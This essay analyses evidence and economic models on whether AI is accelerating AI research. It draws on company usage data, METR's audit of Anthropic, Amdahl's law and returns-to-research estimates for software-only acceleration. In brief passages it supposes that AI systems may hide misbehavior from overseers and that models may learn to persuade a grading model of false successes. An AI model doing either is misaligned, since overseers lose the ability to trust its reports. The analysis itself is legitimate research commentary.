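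The participants' main reason was the time that engineering takes, not how easily a program can score it. Six emphasized that planning and forming hypotheses are vital, but these steps seemed quick compared with implementing the ideas. Coding and debugging took up a lot of everyone's time, even that of senior researchers. One participant added that AI for coding was already making significant progress. This reasoning explains why automating engineering would speed up research the most, but it doesn't show that engineering is the easiest part to automate.

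Evaluators came up indirectly, when the researchers described what held AI back. One said that if an agent tried out a method from a paper and reported that it failed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. Another said that code that gives wrong results without an error message is much harder to debug than code that crashes, and that help with it would be far more useful. A third gave kernel design as an example of reasoning too deep for the models of the time, referring to finding the right way to describe deep learning to the hardware rather than tuning an existing kernel.

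The researchers disagreed much more about pace. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain descriptions, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only a modest effect. One participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Six doubted that AI could soon complete two sample tasks on its own: fixing a difficult bug in chip code, and replacing a model's attention mechanism with a sparser one and retraining it. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The more optimistic researchers were therefore closer on pace, and all eight were right to focus on engineering.

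### The 2025 workshop

A year after the interviews, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held the workshop that led to *When AI Builds AI*. In it, Toner and colleagues rank research tasks, from engineering up to strategy, by the "apparent difficulty" of automating them. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, coming up with ideas and setting strategy. They thought little evidence about those levels might appear until shortly before AI automated the whole process.

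Participants who expected slow progress made an argument similar to the evaluator forecast. They argued that the tasks AI has automated so far may be unusually easy to define, describe and assess. If so, companies are only approaching the next obstacle faster, and rapid progress on these tasks is little evidence of how quickly AI will automate the others.

Some of the uses described in the workshop report don't fit this argument well. AI companies were already using language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data, grade solutions and help with safety training. This work used to require human judgment, and much of it had no exact evaluator. Tolerance of error better explains why it was automated early, because one bad verdict among millions does little harm to a training dataset. An employee of a leading AI company also described using internal AI tools to generate about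 a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks that models train on. Each environment needs a way to reward good attempts, so AI was already helping to build evaluators.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI published a more systematic record in September 2026. The company used Epoch AI's task list to sort the tokens, or pieces of text, that coding agents produced for its research staff. In January, most of the agents' work was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

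By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a person worked. Until June, total agent time had been lower than human working time.

Changes in how OpenAI staff get help support the finding about troubleshooting. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic. This evidence is more convincing than token counts because it shows that researchers asked people for help less often.

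Token counts understate planning because a decision takes few words. If one agent writes a 2,000-token research plan and other agents use two million tokens to carry it out, planning accounts for only about 0.1% of the tokens, even though AI did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue is therefore better evidence than a low token share that AI has not taken over planning.

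OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeed, using another AI agent to classify the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of various lengths, but people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The success rates cover only tasks for which the classifier could establish what had happened, which probably excludes many judgment tasks, such as decisions about research direction.

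### Code at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note published by METR (2026), a researcher suggests several reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same task. It also makes low-stakes code so easy to produce that people ask for code they would never have written themselves. That code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may also be producing code because it is fun. Suppose Claude writes 80% of the code, uses twice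 as many lines as a person would, and half of its code is worth a tenth of the normal value. Eight times as many lines would then be worth about 3.4 times as much as before.

Staff estimates are no more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55, meaning that AI helped about as much as if everyone had worked 55% faster, and a guess of 1.75 for research engineering alone. Even 1.55 is slightly above what one of the 2024 interviewees considered an extremely optimistic upper bound. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and the level of detail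 of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer can't specify in advance what the answer looks like, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent had clearly completed the work without needing corrections.

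A judge that approves some failures would inflate the 76%, but constant error rates could not have produced the rise. Suppose the judge recognizes every real success and also approves 20% of failures. The measured rate of 76% would then mean a true rate of 70%, and the 26% measured six months earlier would mean 7.5%. The true rise would be 62.5 points, compared with the measured 50. The rise would be misleading if newer models had become better at persuading the judge, or if engineers had started assigning easier problems. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term.

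### Google DeepMind's account

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

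The companies' figures are hard to compare because each counts something different:

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code written by Claude | More than 80% |
| Anthropic | Sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks that succeeded without corrections | 76% |
| OpenAI | Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks with at least one human intervention | More than half |
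| Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | About 88% |

All four results could come from companies that use AI in the same way. If an engineer describes a change, corrects the agent twice and then approves the code, that code counts as AI-written by Anthropic's first measure and human-steered by Google DeepMind's. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much of the job AI has automated.

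Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements are compatible if AI does a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same, perhaps because each improvement has become harder to find. The article also links AI's help to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding is stronger evidence about pace because it rests on a measurement.

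### Wide use with partial checks

The wide use of AI for general coding and troubleshooting suggests that it does not need an exact evaluator. Tests cover only some of what a program should do, and no test can establish whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. The company's existing checks, by people and tests, also missed serious errors. When Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai.

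Use of AI agents has also spread quickly among staff whose work is hard to score. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* tracks the output of Codex, its coding agent, for active users in each department. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. The average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI now gets more than 85% of their AI output from Codex. Growth rates depend on the starting level, so customer support may still use agents less than engineering does. But the availability of exact evaluators can't explain why lawyers adopted agents.

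Defenders of the strict version can answer that this use is not automation, because people still read the legal drafts and review the code, and so act as the missing evaluator. That is correct under the strict definition of "automated", but it limits the forecast to the last step, when people stop steering and reviewing. The forecast would then be of little use for predicting which tasks AI speeds up before that.

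A better reply is that troubleshooting often comes with its own check. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Nobody had built an evaluator for this problem, but the crash served as one because it reliably appeared with the flag and disappeared with the fix. Much of the technical help OpenAI's researchers now get from agents may be of this kind. This reply doesn't work for the silent errors the 2024 interviewee described, because nothing visibly changes when someone fixes them.

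Partial checks combined with human review were therefore enough for wide use. Coding also had ample training data and high commercial value, and it took up much of researchers' time. The usage records don't show how much each of these factors contributed. They also can't be used to test the forecast's order of subjects, because OpenAI sorted the work by phase and its data don't show whether kernel engineers handed over more of their work than architecture or alignment researchers did.

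### METR's audit of Anthropic

Google DeepMind's October report illustrates that a large rise in AI use need not speed up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, tried to measure the effect at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased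 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

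Unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. The internal models' scores don't fit that explanation. Google DeepMind found steady progress using its own index, so the two companies may have been improving at different rates, or their indexes may differ.

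METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled, AI's help added about 0.8 times the earlier rate, and other changes alone would have raised progress to 1.2 times that rate. At the ends of METR's range, AI's help would have added 0.24 or 1.6 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but it thought that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the gain. The 80% figure is a judgment by people who had seen the data, so it is less certain than the acceleration itself.

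According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can examine the index but not that evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

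The audit also revealed that Anthropic expressed more certainty in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. A confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

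The wording matters because Anthropic's safety commitments depend on thresholds of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

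### What a checkable index leaves out

Lorica points out that much of METR's public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. The index therefore can't show whether Anthropic's models have also been improving twice as fast at judgment. Their research taste could have stayed the same since October 2025, and a set of coding and mathematics benchmarks would still have produced the same 1.9. Newsroom America reports that METR's capability update two weeks later, by Kinniment and colleagues, included judgment tasks, and that models were weaker on these than on coding.

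The index also doesn't show which of Anthropic's research activities sped up. A new model's score reflects all the work that went into it, from choosing experiments to fixing crashed training runs. Faster engineering could have doubled the pace while people chose experiments as before, or Claude's suggestions could have raised scores by helping people choose better experiments. The usage records make the engineering explanation more likely, since OpenAI's agents did little planning and Anthropic still reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

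Another reason for caution is that, if the forecast is right, AI would help most with improvements that a program can score, and companies would make the fastest progress on the capabilities that benchmarks measure. An index of benchmarks would then rise faster than the models' overall usefulness for research. METR's result fits the forecast, but it would look the same if judgment had improved just as quickly.

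Anthropic could use its own records to investigate whether Claude's research judgment is improving. For each experiment, it could note whether a person or Claude proposed it, how long the decision took, and whether the result ended up in a released model. If Claude's proposals succeeded more often with each new model, that would be evidence of better judgment. If their success rate didn't rise but the time from proposal to result kept falling, the acceleration would probably have come from engineering.

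## What the order implies for acceleration from software alone

METR's audit found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, it also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Whether the acceleration can continue without more chips depends partly on how much the tasks left to people slow down the rest.

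### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing. It says that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work. If AI does 60 of those hours for free and the other 40 stay the same, the same people can finish 2.5 projects in the time that one used to take. If AI does 90 hours, they can finish ten. More generally, if AI does a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast, the speedup is

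1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

Once AI does a task quickly, making it faster adds little. If *a* is 60%, speeding up the automated tasks tenfold makes the whole project 2.2 times as fast, and speeding them up a hundredfold makes it 2.5 times as fast. Automating more tasks helps more, and the last few help most. Going from 60% to 65% raises the limit on the overall speedup from 2.5 to 2.9 times, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20 times. If judgment tasks are automated last, as forecast, much of the acceleration would also come late.

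Anthropic has already run into this limit. As its engineers produced more code with Claude, human code review became a bottleneck. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Working around a slow task

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. Researchers can often change the mix. When experiments take little effort, for instance, they can run ten and spend less time deciding which one to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a production function that allows for this. Let *L* be the labor of human researchers, *X* the labor that AI supplies on the company's chips, measured in the same units, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. As long as AI labor is plentiful enough for people to leave those tasks to it, research output is

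*R* = [α^(1/σ) · *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law if AI labor is unlimited. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

Suppose AI can do 60% of the tasks. With σ at 0.61 and ten times as much AI labor as human labor, output is 5.9 times what people could produce alone. A hundred times as much AI labor raises this to 9.0, and unlimited AI labor to only 10.5. The tasks left to people therefore cap the total at

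*L* · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This cap is very sensitive to σ. With the same 60% of tasks automated, it is 2.5 at σ = 0 and about 220 at σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range. The central value comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, and there is little direct evidence of how well one research task can replace another.

A fixed stock of chips also limits acceleration. If AI running on them can do only as much work as the human staff, total research labor can at most double, even when AI can do every task, because each new task takes chips from the others. Lasting acceleration therefore requires AI to do more kinds of work and more work per chip.

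### How much faster kernels can add

Kernel work helps with the second requirement. Faster kernels let the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments. But each kernel accounts for only part of the running time. AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's training kernels 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken roughly 4–5% of the training time (depending on whether "23% faster" means less time per run or more work per hour), so no speedup of that kernel could have saved more than that.

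The chip also limits how much faster all the kernels together can get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that if kernels run at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double their speed. In one estimate it cites, the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, doubling the speed of every kernel would equal between seven and eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the company could do it only once.

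Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts." Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises this only to 1.98. Progress then stalls until AI starts improving the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making models run faster, and less with architectures. If so, automating tasks in the forecast's order would produce an early burst of progress followed by a slowdown, unless architecture and data work sped up in time.

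### Where past gains came from

Architecture and data have no equally clear ceiling, and algorithmic progress has been fast. Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, needed a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same result. Estimates for the whole development process, also collected by Cunningham and colleagues, range from a 3.5-fold to a tenfold efficiency gain per year. These estimates measure computation rather than hours, so faster kernels are not the main source of the gains.

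Better data may be a large part of the explanation. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think filtering pretraining data probably gives a one-time boost, while companies are only beginning to learn how to build good practice tasks for reinforcement learning. AI could help design those tasks, so this work might keep producing gains for longer. Some other large gains are already used up, such as Tadepalli's examples of removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data.

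Some past gains also depended on increases in computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times at the scale of the leading models. If so, small models would have shown less than half of the large-scale progress, measured in doublings of efficiency. An agent that tests its ideas only on small models could miss much of the gain available at large scale.

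The implications are less clear for a company whose hardware stops growing. If the best new methods work only with ever larger training runs, its progress would slow. But researchers may have found those methods because they were preparing for larger runs. With a fixed amount of computation, they might have looked for different methods and found them.

### The returns parameter

The case for software-only acceleration rests on a feedback loop, which Eth and Davidson describe in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips supply more research labor, which finds still better algorithms. But each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

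The parameter *r* compares them. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and adding more AI researchers doesn't lead to duplicated work. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research workforce. At *r* = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so it takes the same time as the last. In general, each doubling takes

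2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2, it takes 71% as long, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.5, it takes twice as long, and progress slows down.

Tadepalli estimates *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, according to a combination of four estimates. The most relevant one measures how fast the computation needed to reach a fixed score fell on a test of graduate-level science. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92 / 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

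Tadepalli compares this figure with earlier ones, including those by Davidson and Houlden (2025), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The last column of the table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, about a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took six months:

| Estimate | Basis | *r* | Range | Ten doublings |
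|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 123 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 49 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 38 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 34 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 months |
| Eth and Davidson for Forethought | Several areas of software | No central value | 1–4 | 15–60 months |

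At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 60 months. An *r* slightly above 1 therefore makes little difference for years, even though progress accelerates. Most of the ranges include values both above and below 1, and Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and models behind such estimates are flawed.

Tadepalli's own model, in which humans still do some of the research, requires efficiency to grow fast enough and AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. Slow growth in efficiency was usually the tighter constraint, which suggests that early gains in kernels and other ways of running models more efficiently, and the ceiling on those gains, matter more than their small share of research work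 implies.

### Experiments also need chips

These calculations treat research as labor, but AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You (2025) that 90% of the computation OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Tadepalli's model omits this use of chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined how well labor can replace computation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so plentiful AI labor could keep progress accelerating. When they accounted for the growing computation needed for experiments at the scale of leading models, the estimated elasticity of substitution between them fell to about zero, which means AI labor would add little without more chips. Their data on wages and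 research computation were too limited to determine which model is right.

Better algorithms can also let the same chips run more experiments. If the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls to a third each year, the same chips can train three times as many such models. This helps only if those models are still good enough to test new ideas. If testing an idea takes as much computation as the largest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests the chips can run. The benefit therefore depends mainly on how small a useful experiment can be, which is a question about proxy evaluators.

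Faster kernels help here because they free chips for areas where each trial takes a lot of compute. Suppose a company doubles the speed of all its kernels and can test 20 full-sized architectures instead of 10. By the earlier formula for choosing the best candidate, its expected gain in one round rises from 1.54 to 1.87 standard deviations, or by 21%. A two-week test would also finish in a week, so the company could run 52 successive rounds a year instead of 26. If each round builds on the last, the benefit could be much larger than 21%.

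Better judgment about which ideas to train could save even more chips. If Claude Opus 5.5 could predict the results of full-sized training runs as well as it predicted those of Bansal and colleagues' small competition tasks, training the idea it ranked highest out of 100 would gain more than training ten random ones. This would make a fixed stock of chips at least ten times as productive, while kernels at 50% efficiency could at most double in speed. Progress on a judgment task could therefore matter more for acceleration than progress on a task with an exact evaluator.

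AI agents that do research also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If the stock of hardware is fixed, a chip running an agent can't also be used to train a test model.

### What the 2026 figures imply

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much coding agents have sped up research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and other work contribute equally to output, with σ = 1. An eightfold rise in code would then raise a researcher's output by √8, or 2.8 times. The result is almost the same at σ = 0.61, but AI must then have made coding about 16 times as fast, and researchers would have moved much of their time to other work.

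Progress would speed up by less than output per researcher, because it also depends on computation. If labor has a weight of 55% and computation 45%, 2.8 times as much output per researcher speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. This is close to the contribution of AI that METR's audit implies. But the calculation counts every line of code as equally valuable. If eight times as many lines are worth only 3.4 times as much, as in the earlier example, the factor falls to 1.4.

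A speedup of this size doesn't show that progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware. AI might double the pace once, and progress could then slow again as improvements became harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, each better model has to raise research output enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate how much gains in model capability must increase research effort for software progress to sustain itself. In their data, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. Efficiency and research effort have both historically grown about threefold a year, so those seven points would have to triple research effort, an increase of a little over 15% per point.

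They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if the staff estimate of a fourfold gain in output were right, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. With Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold gain, the rise would be less than 3% per point.

An average over 16 points could hide a much stronger effect in the last few. If AI didn't help at all over the first ten points, a fourfold gain over the last six would be 26% per point, well above the threshold. With Redwood's guess in place of the fourfold gain, it would still be under 8% per point. The conclusion therefore depends on survey answers that probably overstate the gain, and on when the gain occurred. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain itself but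 is getting stronger.

### Whether choosing directions limits the whole

If AI keeps taking over work that is easy to score, people will mainly be left to choose research directions. Anthropic argues that relying on people for this need not slow progress much. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work.

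Anthropic adds that acceleration could continue even if Claude never develops good research taste. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and AI does the rest without taking any human time, Amdahl's law gives a 20-fold increase in output, with each person directing far more research than before.

Critics can reply that a small share of working time may have a large effect on results. Tadepalli notes that standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If Tadepalli is right, millions of competent AI agents might not make up for a shortage of people, or models, with excellent judgment.

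Cunningham and colleagues raise a related concern, that agents may quickly find the improvements within their reach and then hit diminishing returns. They compare this to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches and works fast until those are bare. Progress might then continue on benchmarks and well-defined optimization tasks but not on the ideas needed for a major breakthrough. They also acknowledge that a narrow system could discover a new way of learning while trying to raise a benchmark score, and so restart broader progress.

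The disagreement is largely about how far human judgment can be replaced. With 5% of tasks left to people, output is capped at 20 if nothing can replace their judgment, but at more than 2,000 if σ is 0.61. Evaluators probably affect which figure is closer to the truth, because trying many ideas can make up for poor taste only when a score can be used to reject the bad ones, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. The need for people to set direction may therefore limit kernel research only weakly but alignment research strongly.

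Evidence on judgment also matters for Tadepalli's more optimistic result, that AI is taking over human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But models that complete software projects lasting weeks still do badly at comparing two short research proposals. If people still have to do some judgment tasks however long the horizon becomes, the human share of the work stops shrinking and eventually limits progress.

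Anthropic's less cautious view is that models will acquire taste just as they learned to explain jokes. Their improvements in choosing next steps and predicting experimental results are consistent with this, but critics expect models to reach their limit when choosing whole research programs.

### Capabilities and safety

If scored work speeds up first, capabilities research may pull ahead of safety research. Suppose that AI takes over 80% of capabilities work and 50% of alignment work, and that Amdahl's law holds in both fields. Capabilities research would then become five times as fast and alignment research twice as fast.

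This conclusion assumes, among other things, that people can score a smaller share of the alignment work that matters, partly because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI systems may hide misbehavior. Even then, the slower pace of conceptual work would matter less if solving the alignment problems that have benchmarks removed most of the danger.

Companies would also have to leave their staff where they are. Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers in the example work on alignment. If the company moved another 12 to alignment, both fields would run a little over four times as fast as before. Capabilities research would lose relatively little speed, but the new alignment staff would have to be good at the work that AI can't do. Chan and colleagues note that automation could also free people for oversight, or companies could use the time saved to advance capabilities further.

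A further assumption is that a limited supply of chips doesn't slow capabilities research more than alignment research. If capabilities research needs many full-sized training runs and alignment research needs mostly thinking and small experiments, a fixed stock of hardware would slow capabilities more. AI labor might then help alignment catch up. This depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of advanced systems, and the failure of the weak-to-strong method on a production model suggests they may not predict it well.

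AI could also make oversight easier. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers leave detailed logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. But automated researchers produce more work to check, and people may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to find errors in it.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how much AI speeds up safety and capabilities research, starting with staff surveys and tests of AI on both kinds of work. Randomized trials comparing people with AI would give better evidence but take much more effort. When they published in March 2026, it was unclear whether AI had raised the productivity of safety teams and other teams by different amounts.
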